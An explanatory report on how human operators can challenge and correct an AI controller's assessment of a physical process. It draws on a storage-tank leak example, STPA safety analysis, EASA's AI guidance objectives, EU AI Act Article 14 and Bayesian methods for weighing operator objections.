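# How human operators can challenge and refine an AI controller's assessment of a process and its explanations

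## What an AI controller believes about a process, and where an operator can disagree

A controlled process is a physical system, such as a chemical plant, a power grid or the air traffic in a sector, that needs constant adjustment to stay within safe limits. An AI controller chooses or recommends control actions for such a process, and the operator is the person responsible for the process while the controller is working. The controller bases its actions and recommendations on its assessment of the process's current state, the cause of any fault and what is likely to happen next. This assessment is sometimes wrong, and engineers, psychologists and regulators have worked on how operators can find errors and get them corrected.

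### The control loop

Safety engineers describe control as a loop. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for a method of hazard analysis, draws the loop with a controller at the top and the controlled process at the bottom. Control actions travel down through actuators such as valves and motors, and feedback travels up from sensors. The controller contains a process model, which holds what the handbook calls the controller's beliefs, and a control algorithm, which picks an action given those beliefs. A belief in this sense does not require a mind. In the handbook's running example, an aircraft braking unit, one belief is that the aircraft has landed, based on switches that detect weight on the wheels. The handbook counts even the tuning constants of an ordinary industrial controller as beliefs about how strongly the process responds.

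With an AI controller, it helps to divide the control loop into smaller steps. Sensors provide readings. State estimation combines them with knowledge of the plant to infer what is probably true of it, including quantities that no sensor measures. Diagnosis identifies a cause for anything abnormal, and forecasting predicts what will happen next. The controller then acts, and the effects appear in the next readings. Some controllers have a separate program for each step. In a trained neural network, the steps may blur together, and there may be no list of beliefs to read. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model as the understanding of the process that it has from training.

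Psychologists studying people arrived at much the same steps. In 1988, Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving what matters, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, uses this definition. It also cites a later review in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance.

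The committee wants AI systems to have their own situation models. It expects these to differ from people's because AI systems and people receive different inputs and interpret them through different general models. Engineers have already applied the three levels to machines. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes projecting what other road users will do as a central part of planning a self-driving car's path. The European aviation regulator, EASA, refers to an AI system's "situation representation".

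Operators have reason to examine a controller's assessment of a process even when its actions seem sensible. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the outputs of newer AI systems can hide a deep divergence between the system's understanding of a situation and the human's. It calls for systems to record, in a structured form, the inputs they attended to and the futures they considered. The paper's argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it. In a plant, for example, an operator may agree with a controller's decision to leave a valve alone, but for incompatible reasons, and the disagreement surfaces only when conditions change.

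### A tank that may or may not be leaking

A storage tank has a flow meter on its inlet, another on its outlet, and a single level transmitter, which measures how full the tank is. The transmitter shows the level falling, and the metered flows do not account for the fall, so the AI controller diagnoses a leak and opens the inlet valve further to keep the tank from running empty. The operator sees that the ground under the tank is dry and thinks the transmitter may have drifted and now reads too low. If so, there is no leak, and the extra inflow will soon make the tank overflow.

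A leak and a drifting transmitter produce the same falling level reading. The flow meter readings can't distinguish between them, because leaked liquid doesn't pass through the meters and drift involves no flow. The controller's action may then make the error worse. If the reading drifts down faster than the level actually rises, it keeps falling while the tank fills, which looks just like a worsening leak.

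The operator could be disputing a reading, the estimated state, the cause, the forecast or the chosen action. An operator who suspects that a transmitter has drifted is disputing the reading. The estimated state is the level that the controller infers, which can be wrong even when the transmitter works perfectly. Many level transmitters measure pressure at the bottom of the tank, which drops when the liquid is lighter, even if the level has not changed. Leveson and Thomas describe an equivalent in aviation, where the wheel-speed signal may momentarily reach zero during anti-skid braking, so the braking unit registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake.

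The operator may instead accept that the level is falling but dispute that a leak is the cause, because somebody left a drain valve open. An operator who accepts that there is a leak can still dispute the forecast that the tank will run empty, because if the hole is halfway up the wall, the leak will stop when the level drops to it. An operator can also accept the entire assessment and dispute only the action, for example because the tank holds solvent and pumping more in would spill more on the ground.

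These five points match the levels of situation awareness fairly well. The reading belongs to perception, the state and the cause to comprehension, and the forecast to projection, while the action comes after all three. The National Academies similarly divide uncertainty into uncertainty about data, comprehension, projection and decision. State and cause are separate points because different evidence settles them. Someone with a dipstick can check the level in a minute, but finding out why it fell may take an inspection.

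The order also matters because an error in the controller's assessment affects everything it computes from that assessment, while an objection to the action doesn't correct any earlier step. For example, telling the controller to stop filling a tank doesn't change its assessment that the tank is leaking.

An assessment can also be false when no part is broken. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a process model can come to differ from reality. Feedback may be incorrect, like the drifting transmitter's. It may be correct but misread or ignored, it may arrive late or never, or the design may never have provided it, as with the second level transmitter that nobody installed on this tank. The Mars Polar Lander is a well-known case of misreading. According to *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), the footpad sensors picked up a vibration, within design limits, when the legs deployed during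 the descent. The computer treated the momentary signal as touchdown and shut off the engines, as specified, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 km/h.

### Overriding the action and contesting the assessment

An operator can override a controller by stopping or replacing its action, whether or not its assessment changes. Contesting means telling the controller that part of its assessment is wrong, so that it must respond or revise the assessment.

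Suppose the operator prevents an overflow by closing the inlet valve by hand. The controller's assessment still includes a leak, and the level reading is still low, so once the operator hands control back, the same algorithm processes the same inputs and opens the valve again. The outcome could be worse if the algorithm assumes its earlier commands took effect, which Leveson and Thomas describe as a common flaw. The controller would then record the valve as open, detect no rise in the level, and infer a bigger leak.

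An operator's override can fail because the command has to pass through the controller. In *STPA intro*, Thomas describes the 2008 crash of a Learjet 60 in South Carolina. During a rejected take-off, a tyre exploded and damaged sensors on the landing gear, so the computer believed the aircraft was in flight. When the pilots commanded reverse thrust, the computer ignored the command and increased thrust instead. Thomas warns that the accident had many causes, but one was that the pilots' command did not correct the computer's mistaken belief that the aircraft was in flight.

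An operator's objection must be able to change what the controller does. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that when a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must offer a way to change the conclusion and then act on the changed one. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". It can mean that a person receives information, as when a colleague keeps them in the loop, or that the person's decision alters what the machine does, as in a control loop with a return path. A vendor can use the phrase to suggest the second while offering only the first. By the standard of a control loop, a comment box that feeds only a logbook gives the operator no means of contesting the controller's assessment.

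The operator may still be wrong. The tank may really be leaking, perhaps under the insulation where nobody can see it. If the operator then persuades the controller to disregard its only level transmitter, the controller loses its level measurement when it most needs it. This is a reason to treat an objection as evidence, recorded with its source, rather than simply overwrite the assessment.

Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, built a similar system for handing over an unfinished task from one worker to the next. Their software converts the system's records and the departing worker's written report into a common format, matches the facts in the two accounts, flags conflicts and records the source of each fact. On 13 task states from a controlled experiment, the combined account preserved more useful information than either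 source alone and contained much less misinformation than a language model's direct summary of both. The researchers scored the reports against the true state of the task but did not observe anyone resuming work from them, so the benefit to a person taking over is still an estimate. For the tank, the same approach would keep both the transmitter's reading of a falling level and the operator's report of dry ground until the conflict was resolved.

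### Which interventions reach the assessment

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the fullest catalogue of what an operator might do to a running AI system. Herrmann defines an intervention as a change to the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case, after which the automation resumes. An emergency stop instead shuts the system down, and reconfiguration changes it permanently. Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they demand, which depends mostly on how much the operator has to plan and anticipate. The tank examples and the last column below are additions to Herrmann's ranking.

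| Level | Intervention | In the tank example | Does it reach the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause the automation | Freeze the inlet valve for ten minutes | No |
| 2 | Take over detailed control | Work the valve by hand | No |
| 3 | Change data, thresholds or rules for the present situation | Mark the transmitter as faulty, or enter a level measured by dipstick | Yes, if the diagnosis uses what changed; a cap on inflow would not count |
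| 4 | Make a change in order to see its effect | Rerun the forecast from the flow meters alone | Yes, as a trial |
| 5 | Make a change for a future period | Disregard the transmitter until a technician has recalibrated it | On the same condition as level 3 |
| 6 | Influence several linked processes, minding side effects | Correct the level here and in the controller of the unit downstream | On the same condition as level 3 |

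Pausing and taking over are overrides. Operators can contest the controller's assessment only from level 3 upwards, and even there it depends on what they change. In one of Herrmann's examples, a driver wants a self-parking car to keep off the soil around a tree, and stands in front of the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle. The car turns earlier, as desired, but in response to an input that misrepresents the problem. A plant operator who feeds the controller a false high level to get a valve closed likewise affects its assessment without correcting it.

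The time limit also helps in some cases and not in others. Herrmann defends it with the example of truck drivers who switch off an emergency braking assistant where cars merge closely in front of them, then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspends the assistant for a set time would solve this. A timed pause helps little with the tank, because the transmitter is still wrong when the pause ends. For recurring interventions, Herrmann proposes recording each one with the operator's reasons and reconfiguring the system if the same one is needed repeatedly. A faulty instrument needs something between a timed pause and a reconfiguration, a correction that lasts until the repair, and level 5 comes closest to this.

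Herrmann also wants interfaces that let people intervene separately in sensing, deciding and acting. This division is coarser than the five points of dispute, since "deciding" covers everything from interpreting data to planning. Herrmann derived the whole scheme analytically, taking the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions. Herrmann found no complete intervention interface to test, and points out that laboratory studies are hard when the problems to be studied are rare and unforeseen.

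### Why explanation and contest need each other

An operator can dispute only what the controller shows. If the screen shows only the position of the inlet valve, the operator can object only to the controller's action. If it also shows "leak suspected", the operator can dispute the cause. To challenge the transmitter reading behind that diagnosis, the operator must also see that the diagnosis depends on it. Some of the research behind the National Academies report recommends displaying the raw data that went into an assessment so that people can spot its limits. In Herrmann's parking car example, the driver needs to know whether a camera is dirty or the software is misinterpreting a clear picture, because the two problems call for different interventions.

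Some experimental support comes from a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, described by the National Academies, in which people decided whether to follow an AI agent's recommendations. When the display added the agent's reasoning, people correctly rejected bad recommendations 12% more often and correctly accepted good ones 11% more often. Adding the agent's uncertainty helped mainly with rejecting bad recommendations, increasing correct rejections by a further 14% and correct acceptances by a further 2%.

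However, the same committee doubts that people can absorb long explanations when their workload is high, and expects that in fast-moving situations they will rely on what the display already shows. It cites researchers who call the typical AI explanation a soliloquy because it gives the system's entire reasoning to someone who wanted one part of it. A layered explanation is meant to avoid this by giving the most important points first and more detail on request.

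Disputes often begin with those requests. At the tank, the top layer might read "probable leak, increasing inflow". An operator who asks for the grounds learns that the level is falling faster than the metered flows can explain. If they then ask about the level figure, they might learn that it comes from a single transmitter last calibrated fourteen months ago, which gives them something specific to object to.

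## What aviation and AI rules require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which decides whether aircraft and aviation equipment may operate in the EU, has written unusually explicit guidance on what people should be able to request from an AI system and change in it. Most of this guidance is in Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024. Issue 02 gives companies an early view of what they will probably have to demonstrate before EASA approves a machine-learning system, but it is not law. It consists of numbered objectives, many followed by "anticipated means of compliance", which suggest how a company could meet the objective.

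EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At level 1A, a system improves what people perceive, for example by highlighting nearby traffic on a cockpit display. At level 1B, it helps them decide, for example by suggesting where to divert. Level 2 systems can make and carry out decisions under human oversight. At level 2A, "cooperation", the division of tasks is fixed in advance and the operator gets feedback on what the system has done. At level 2B, "collaboration", the operator and the system share situation awareness and can change the strategy as they go. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with one human pilot. A level 3A system works independently, but a person can override it when necessary, and a level 3B system has no operator.

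EASA wants operators to receive explanations from level 1B upwards, but its objectives on correcting the system apply only at level 2B. For level 3A, Issue 02 mentions explanations good enough to support an override but leaves detailed guidance for later. Operators would therefore have the strongest means of contesting an assessment at level 2B and might lose them at the next level up, where a wrong assessment can do more damage before anyone notices.

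### What an explanation should let the operator do

EASA's test of a relevant explanation is whether the operator can use it to judge if a decision or action is appropriate (objective EXP-12). A company should first work out what explanation each output needs (EXP-10), and then present it clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11). EASA suggests some possible contents:

- the goal of the action
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
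- the steps of its reasoning, or the weight it gave each factor
- the features of the situation that it took into account
- any trade-off it made, such as cost against risk
- the sources of its data

The sources behind an AI controller's assessment matter a great deal to an operator who wants to contest it. EASA compares them to weather information in a cockpit, where one pilot needs to know which source the other used because sources differ in the values they give and in their reliability. At the storage tank, the source is the single level transmitter.

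The right amount of detail depends on the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and their trust in the system (EXP-13). EASA wants concise explanations when time is short and allows richer ones when the workload is low. It recognises that a terse explanation can leave the operator without enough understanding, while a long one takes up attention. Where the level of detail is adjustable, operators should be able to set it (EXP-14). EASA also suggests that the designer choose defaults and that the system adjust the level automatically within limits fixed at the design stage.

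An operator's trust in an AI system may be a poor basis for deciding how much detail its explanations should include. EASA reasons that operators may accept less detail when they trust the system and ask for more when they distrust it. But an operator who trusts a controller too much is most likely to overlook a faulty transmitter. If the system shortened its explanations to match that trust, it would remove the evidence that could have shown the operator that the trust was misplaced.

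EXP-16 is the closest EASA comes to asking for a layered explanation. Under this objective, operators should be able to request an explanation or more detail on one. EASA does not specify what the first layer should contain, so a company could meet the objective by showing only "increasing inflow" at first and putting the leak diagnosis behind a button. The objective also helps only operators who already have a reason to ask.

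EXP-15 covers when a system should give its explanations. If a system can lower an aircraft's landing gear, EASA wants it to tell the crew beforehand, because the gear affects how the aircraft performs. In time-critical situations, EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations, so they can come later. EASA also allows for the operator putting the system on hold before it acts and asking why. At the tank, that pause would let the operator dispute the diagnosis before the inlet valve opens. An explanation given after the valve opens can still lead to a correction, but the level will already be rising.

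Finally, companies should ensure that their explanations are valid (EXP-17). EASA offers no means of compliance for this objective, although the other objectives lose most of their value without it. Suppose a neural network opens the inlet valve because of a pattern in the flow readings, but a separate explanation program attributes the action to the level transmitter. Even if the explanation were clear, prompt and suitably brief, an operator who challenged it would be disputing a reading that played no part in the decision.

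### Changing the situation representation

For level 2B, EASA adds objectives on human-AI teaming. The first eight concern how the system and the operator each understand the situation, and what they do when they disagree. The storage tank examples are not EASA's.

| Objective | What the system should be able to do | At the storage tank |
|---|---|---|
| HF-01 | Build its own situation representation | Combine the level and flow readings into an estimate of the tank's state |
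| HF-02 | Reinforce the operator's situation awareness | Bring up the level trend when the operator plans a transfer |
| HF-03 | Support shared situation awareness | Take in the operator's report that the transmitter has drifted |
| HF-04 | Ask the operator to cross-check decisions that need validation under the procedures | Ask for confirmation before opening the inlet valve fully |
| HF-05 | In a complex situation, identify a suboptimal strategy and argue for a better one; act on a rejection | Suggest a slower filling rate, and respond if the operator refuses |
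| HF-06 | In an abnormal situation, share the diagnosis, root cause, remedy and expected consequences; act on the operator's arguments | Report a probable leak, and respond to the point that the ground is dry |
| HF-07 | Detect poor decisions by the operator when time is short, then alert and assist | Warn an operator who closes the inlet while the tank seems to be emptying |
| HF-08 | Propose alternatives and support its positions | Suggest a dipstick measurement, with the reason for it |

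EASA calls the machine equivalent of situation awareness "situation representation" to avoid personifying AI. The representation consists of data on the environment, the system and the operator, processed so that the system can project what will happen in the near future. Its content is similar to that of an AI controller's assessment, but it also includes the operator's state.

HF-03 requires only that the system "enable and support a shared situation awareness". Its means of compliance adds that this shared awareness should reflect the operator's, and that the system should be able to modify its own situation awareness "on end user request". This is the clearest provision in Issue 02 for contesting an assessment rather than overriding an action. But means of compliance are suggestions, so a company could try to satisfy HF-03 in another way, perhaps with a shared display that the operator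 can read but not change.

EASA also leaves open what the operator may modify. The operator could mark the transmitter as faulty, which would change one input and let the controller recalculate its assessment. The operator could also replace the conclusion "leak" with "no leak", but the suspect reading would remain and the next calculation might produce a leak again. Both are modifications on request. HF-03 does not require the system to record who made the change, keep the earlier value or check the change against later data.

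The additions to HF-05 and HF-06, which EASA calls corollary objectives, cover what happens after the operator disagrees. Under HF-05, the system must process and act on a rejection of its proposal. The operator doesn't have to give a reason, so a rejection may convey only that the operator doesn't want the proposed action. The system could probably comply by withdrawing the proposal without changing the assessment behind it.

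HF-06 requires more, because the system has to act on arguments, and an argument can be about the diagnosis. The operator who points out that the ground is dry gives a reason to doubt that there is a leak. But the means of compliance deals almost entirely with the system's side of the exchange: identifying the problem, sharing the diagnosis, finding the root cause, describing a remedy and setting out the consequences. It gives no comparable steps for weighing what the operator contributes.

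EASA wants a system to recognise whether it has stopped functioning, is functioning but producing inappropriate output, or could function but is relying on unreliable information. A drifting transmitter on the tank is a source of unreliable information, and the operator's argument might be the only sign of the drift.

### When the operator's correction is wrong

EASA's HF-05 and HF-07 address operators' mistakes. HF-05 is partly a response to cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under stress fixes on one solution and stops considering others. HF-07 deals with hurried decisions. Under HF-07, the system should detect that time is short from the phase of flight, the rate of interaction or stress in the operator's voice, then predict where the operator's decision will lead and suggest a better one. EASA adds that whether a decision is poor depends on the information the person had when making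 it.

The system makes this comparison using its own situation representation, which may be wrong. Suppose the level transmitter has drifted and the operator, who knows this, closes the inlet valve to prevent an overflow. In the controller's representation, the tank is leaking and the operator has just cut off its supply. This looks like a poor decision by HF-07's criteria, so the controller raises an alert against the correct action. If the argument has made the operator's voice tense, the system counts that as further evidence of a hurried decision.

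Modifying the representation first, under HF-03, would prevent the false alert, but it would also disable the alert when the operator is wrong. If the representation has been changed to show a real leak as drift, the controller has no basis for an alert when the operator closes the valve. HF-07 can protect against a mistaken correction only if the controller keeps the disputed reading and continues to work out what would follow if it were true.

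The teaming objectives do not specify what the representation should contain after a mistaken correction. They let the system object, through HF-05 and HF-08, and request a cross-check where procedures call for one. HF-03 favours the operator's awareness, which suggests that the operator should prevail in the end. This is in tension with HF-01, where EASA expects that a system's picture may be "significantly more detailed, reactive and thorough" than a person's. The controller could store both its own account and the operator's, with their sources, as Bishop and colleagues' task handover software does, and give a conditional alert, such as "If the transmitter is right, the tank will be empty in forty minutes." The operator could then prevail while the controller kept the evidence against the correction.

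A related problem arises under HF-12, which says that a system that converses in ordinary speech should detect when the operator may have misinterpreted it. EASA notes that this can happen when the operator is dealing with something outside the system's situation representation. Dry ground would be an example for any controller without a sensor there. Signs of misinterpretation include several similar requests in a short time and later corrections to an action. The remedies include asking both sides to clarify, which could reveal the missing fact, and repeating the message with more emphasis or at a higher volume. An operator who repeats an objection because the controller is wrong shows the same signs as one who has misunderstood, so the system could respond by repeating its message more loudly.

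EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes already require flight decks that help crews manage their own errors, and Issue 02 has a separate section on error management. EASA found no existing requirements covering all of air traffic management to which it could add human factors requirements for AI.

### The proposed rule and Issue 03

EASA took the first step from guidance to regulation on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It describes the notice as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice still focuses on levels 1 and 2. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone website 120magl, the specification on human-centred design covers explanations during operation, shared situation awareness, changes in task allocation,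 and error management. Those are the main themes of Issue 02's human factors chapter. The article does not mention modifying the system's representation on request, but its summary of the specification is only a few lines long, so the omission is weak evidence that EASA dropped the idea.

According to 120magl, the proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn while in service, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA explains that learning must take place offline and that updates to the model must go through a controlled and documented change process.

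The ban on learning in service limits what a correction can achieve. An operator could still correct the controller's representation of the present situation, since that does not require retraining. But if the model tends to mistake drifting transmitters for leaks, operators will have to keep correcting that mistake at other tanks until the company releases an update. The ban is sensible because a controller that learned from every objection would also learn from mistaken ones, and would no longer be the version EASA had approved.

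The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits on AI's authority. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such work. Its position would protect pilots' power to overrule a system, but their ability to correct it would depend on the system's design. The association's demand for systems open to scrutiny would at least help pilots see what needed correcting.

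Systems subject to the level 2B objectives may be years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a more modest system, FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference. This cockpit assistant helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, wants its reasoning to be traceable and says the pilot remains the decision-maker. It seems to fit level 1B, where the Issue 02 objectives include explanations but not a representation that the crew can modify.

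On 3 June 2026, EASA released proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to systems with more authority. Comments are due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers level 3, including operations where the operator is remote or absent.

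mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for level 3. In "remote oversight" a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In "delegated oversight" an independent technical system takes over the watching. Remote oversight has an obvious weakness when the assessment itself is wrong. A controller that has confidently diagnosed a leak may see no reason to alert anyone to a faulty transmitter, and the person who could have noticed the dry ground never gets the call. Delegated oversight could catch the error if the second system had its own evidence, such as another level sensor, but no operator would be there to contest anything.

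The proposed rule was not yet binding in September 2026. Ryan reports that comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March and that the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses. A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

### Article 14 of the AI Act and other sectors

The EU AI Act, which covers AI in general, requires less than HF-03. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

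A controller could satisfy these requirements even if nobody could change its diagnosis. Reversing an output is the closest thing to a correction, but it doesn't have to affect the data or reasoning that produced the output. Article 14's treatment of over-reliance, however, usefully balances HF-07, which has the system look for the operator's mistakes.

The article applies indirectly to aviation, because under Article 108 of the Act EASA builds the high-risk requirements into aviation's own rules. It applies more directly to AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these components, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

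In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes a workable human role in terms of training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The list doesn't include correcting the system's assessment, though recovery might cover it. In the nuclear sector, a document on characterising AI from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) proposes levels of autonomy and lists factors that affect how much human oversight a system needs. Neither the autonomy level nor the amount of oversight determines whether the operator can correct an assessment, because a person who watches a controller continuously may still only be able to stop it.

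Rules and guidance show what regulators expect, and operators and buyers can hold a manufacturer to them. But they can't show that an operator with the required controls will notice a wrong diagnosis, or that the controller will respond well to the objection. EASA acknowledges in Issue 02 that nobody can yet fully understand the complexity of human-AI teams, and it supports HF-01 to HF-08 with reasoning and operational examples rather than trials. MLEAP, its research project on approving machine learning, studied the completeness of data and how well models generalise and withstand disturbances. That work is relevant to how often an assessment will be wrong, but not to whether an operator can correct it.

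## Calculating how an objection should change the assessment

Under EASA's HF-06, a system acts on the operator's arguments, but EASA does not specify how much an argument should change the diagnosis. Bayesian statistics offers a way to calculate this by treating an objection as evidence, whose strength depends on how often such reports are right. Computational argumentation offers another, treating the objection as a counterargument to a particular claim or to a reason for that claim. The storage tank figures in both calculations are illustrative.

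### The objection as evidence

Suppose the controller puts the probability of a leak at 0.90, which makes the odds 9 to 1. The operator sends a technician to inspect the tank, and the technician reports no leak. A technician may overlook a real leak or mistake rainwater for one, so assume that the probability of a "no leak" report is 0.1 if there is a leak and 0.9 if there is none.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a report is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a leak against no leak, the ratio here is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 1/9. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

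odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Multiplying 9 by 1/9 gives odds of 1 to 1, so the controller's belief in a leak should fall from 0.90 to 0.50. With a less reliable check, which reports "no leak" with probability 0.3 if there is a leak and 0.7 if there is none, the odds fall only to about 3.9 to 1 and the belief to 0.79. (Some interfaces show users the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, known as the weight of evidence.)

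| Belief in a leak before the report | After the reliable report | After the less reliable report | After wrongly counting the reliable report twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

The effect of an objection depends heavily on how confident the controller already is. A check that lowers a belief of 0.90 to 0.50 would lower a belief of 0.99 only to about 0.92, and no report can change a belief of exactly 1. An overconfident controller will therefore adjust too little to correct objections, even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

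This gives the operator a reason to ask where the 0.90 came from. If the only alternative to a leak is a drifting transmitter, it can't have come from the falling level reading, because both would produce the same reading and the likelihood ratio would be 1. The 9 to 1 odds must reflect something else, such as maintenance records in which leaks are nine times as common as drifting transmitters. An operator who knows that this tank's transmitter has a bad history could dispute those odds before anyone walks out to the tank.

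### Counting each report once

The last column of the table shows what happens if the technician radios in the result, the operator also writes it in the shift log, and the controller counts it twice. The odds of a leak fall from 9:1 to 1:9, so the controller becomes 90% sure that there is no leak, even though the technician walked around the tank only once.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, states that likelihoods can be multiplied only if the measurements are independent given the true state. Otherwise, the designer has to model their joint probability or use a more conservative method that remains valid when the relationship between the errors is unknown.

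Reports from two people can also count as only one piece of evidence. Suppose a second technician inspects the same ground. If the first would miss only leaks hidden under the insulation, the second would miss them too, and both would mistake the same puddle for a leak. The probability that both report "no leak" is then still 0.1 if there is a leak and 0.9 if there isn't, so the second inspection adds nothing. A dipstick measurement is more useful because it fails for different reasons.

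Engineers have several defences against double counting. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) describes covariance intersection, a way of combining estimates cautiously when the correlation between their errors is unknown. It also describes methods against "data incest", in which a system absorbs the same information more than once. These methods use the path that information took to stop this from happening. PACT, the paper's system for human-robot collaboration, requires an explicit statement of what counts as a separate unit of evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) examines the same problem in language models that combine evidence.

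Data incest is a particular risk in a control room. An operator who reads "probable leak" and replies "yes, looks like a leak" may only be repeating the controller's conclusion. If the controller treats that reply as independent evidence, its confidence grows although nobody has learned anything new about the tank. Recording the source of each fact would help, but the record must also include what the operator had seen before replying.

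### How far to trust a person's reports

The probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 describe how reliable the technician is. Roboticists have worked on estimating such figures because people can tell a search robot things its sensors miss but can also be wrong.

Wakayama and Ahmed (2021), in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*, simulated a rover looking for four rock specimens on Mars with the help of an astronaut. The astronaut's positive reports were wrong 10% of the time when based on the rover's camera and 20% when based on a drone's. They could also be ambiguous, since "some good calcite" might refer to either of two calcite specimens. A plant operator's report that "the transmitter is off" is similarly ambiguous if the tank has several transmitters.

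For each report, the rover calculated the probability that the report referred to each specimen, or to none of them. It then averaged its earlier beliefs with those it would hold if the report were right, weighting them by these probabilities. The rover found all four specimens in 19 of 20 runs. When it accepted every report as correct, it never found all four and averaged 1.4 specimens, fewer than the 2.4 it averaged without human help. A version that kept only the most probable interpretation of each report found all four in 5 runs, which supports keeping the alternatives open.

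The same calculation for the tank shows a drawback, because the controller discounts reports that contradict its existing belief. Suppose that 20% of reports are mistaken and that a mistaken report is equally likely to be "leak" or "no leak". If the controller's belief in a leak is 0.90 and the reliable technician reports "no leak", the probability that the report is mistaken rises from 0.20 to 0.41, and the belief in a leak falls to 0.66 instead of 0.50. If the controller's belief in a leak had been 0.10, it would have put the probability that the same report was mistaken at 0.13.

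This discount makes sense if the 0.90 is well founded. If the 0.90 is wrong, the controller discounts the operator's objection most heavily when the assessment most needs correcting. Wakayama and Ahmed give an example in which their method calculated that a false report was less likely to be mistaken than a true one, because the false report pointed to a place the rover had already rated as likely to contain the specimen. In their tests, the rover did worse when the assumed error rate for the astronaut was too low than when it was too high, so they recommend conservative assumptions. On a plant, such assumptions would also weaken every correct objection.

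A controller could instead learn each operator's reliability from experience. Seo and Kia (2023), in *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization*, simulated three drones tracking a moving target while two operators circled its position on a screen. They represented each operator's reliability as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters work roughly as counts of successes and failures, and the average reliability is the first parameter divided by the sum of both.

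In a simplified version for the tank, an operator might start with parameters of 2 and 2. After eight confirmed reports and one refuted report, the parameters would be 10 and 3, for an average reliability of 0.77. A "no leak" report from this operator would lower the controller's belief in a leak from 0.90 to 0.73. A new operator would have an average of 0.5, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 in a yes-or-no dispute, so their first objection would have no effect. The designer would therefore need to give new operators a starting average above 0.5.

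When the drones' detectors worked most of the time, human input reduced the average tracking error only slightly, from 0.390 to 0.375 metres. When the drones lost the target seven times for a few seconds, it reduced the error from 0.647 to 0.480 metres. The operator's input helped most when the detectors failed, which is encouraging for contesting an assessment.

Two features of the method would cause problems in a control room. Seo and Kia assume that operators and sensors exchange no information, but plant operators look at sensor readings all day. The system also scores operators against its own combined estimate of the target's position, so an operator who is right when the system is wrong would be rated less reliable. A plant could avoid this by updating an operator's reliability only after an independent check, such as a dipstick measurement, but many disputes will never be checked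 independently.

### Choosing what to ask the operator

A controller can ask the operator about something it cannot sense, such as whether the ground is dry, without waiting for an objection. It can use the same probabilities to work out which questions are worth asking.

Suppose the controller opens the inlet valve further only when its belief in a leak exceeds 0.6. If the belief is 0.90, the reliable check is worth requesting because it has an 18% chance of reporting "no leak", which would lower the belief to 0.50 and change the action. The less reliable check could lower the belief only to 0.79, so neither result would change the action. Asking the operator whether the display shows a falling level would not help, since it would show one whether the cause is a leak or a drifting transmitter.

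In *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search*, Burks, Loefgren and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with real robots. A "cop" robot hunted a "robber" robot in a mock home while a person watched through security cameras. The person could volunteer information or answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robber was in the kitchen. The cop ranked possible questions by how much the answers were likely to help it catch the robber.

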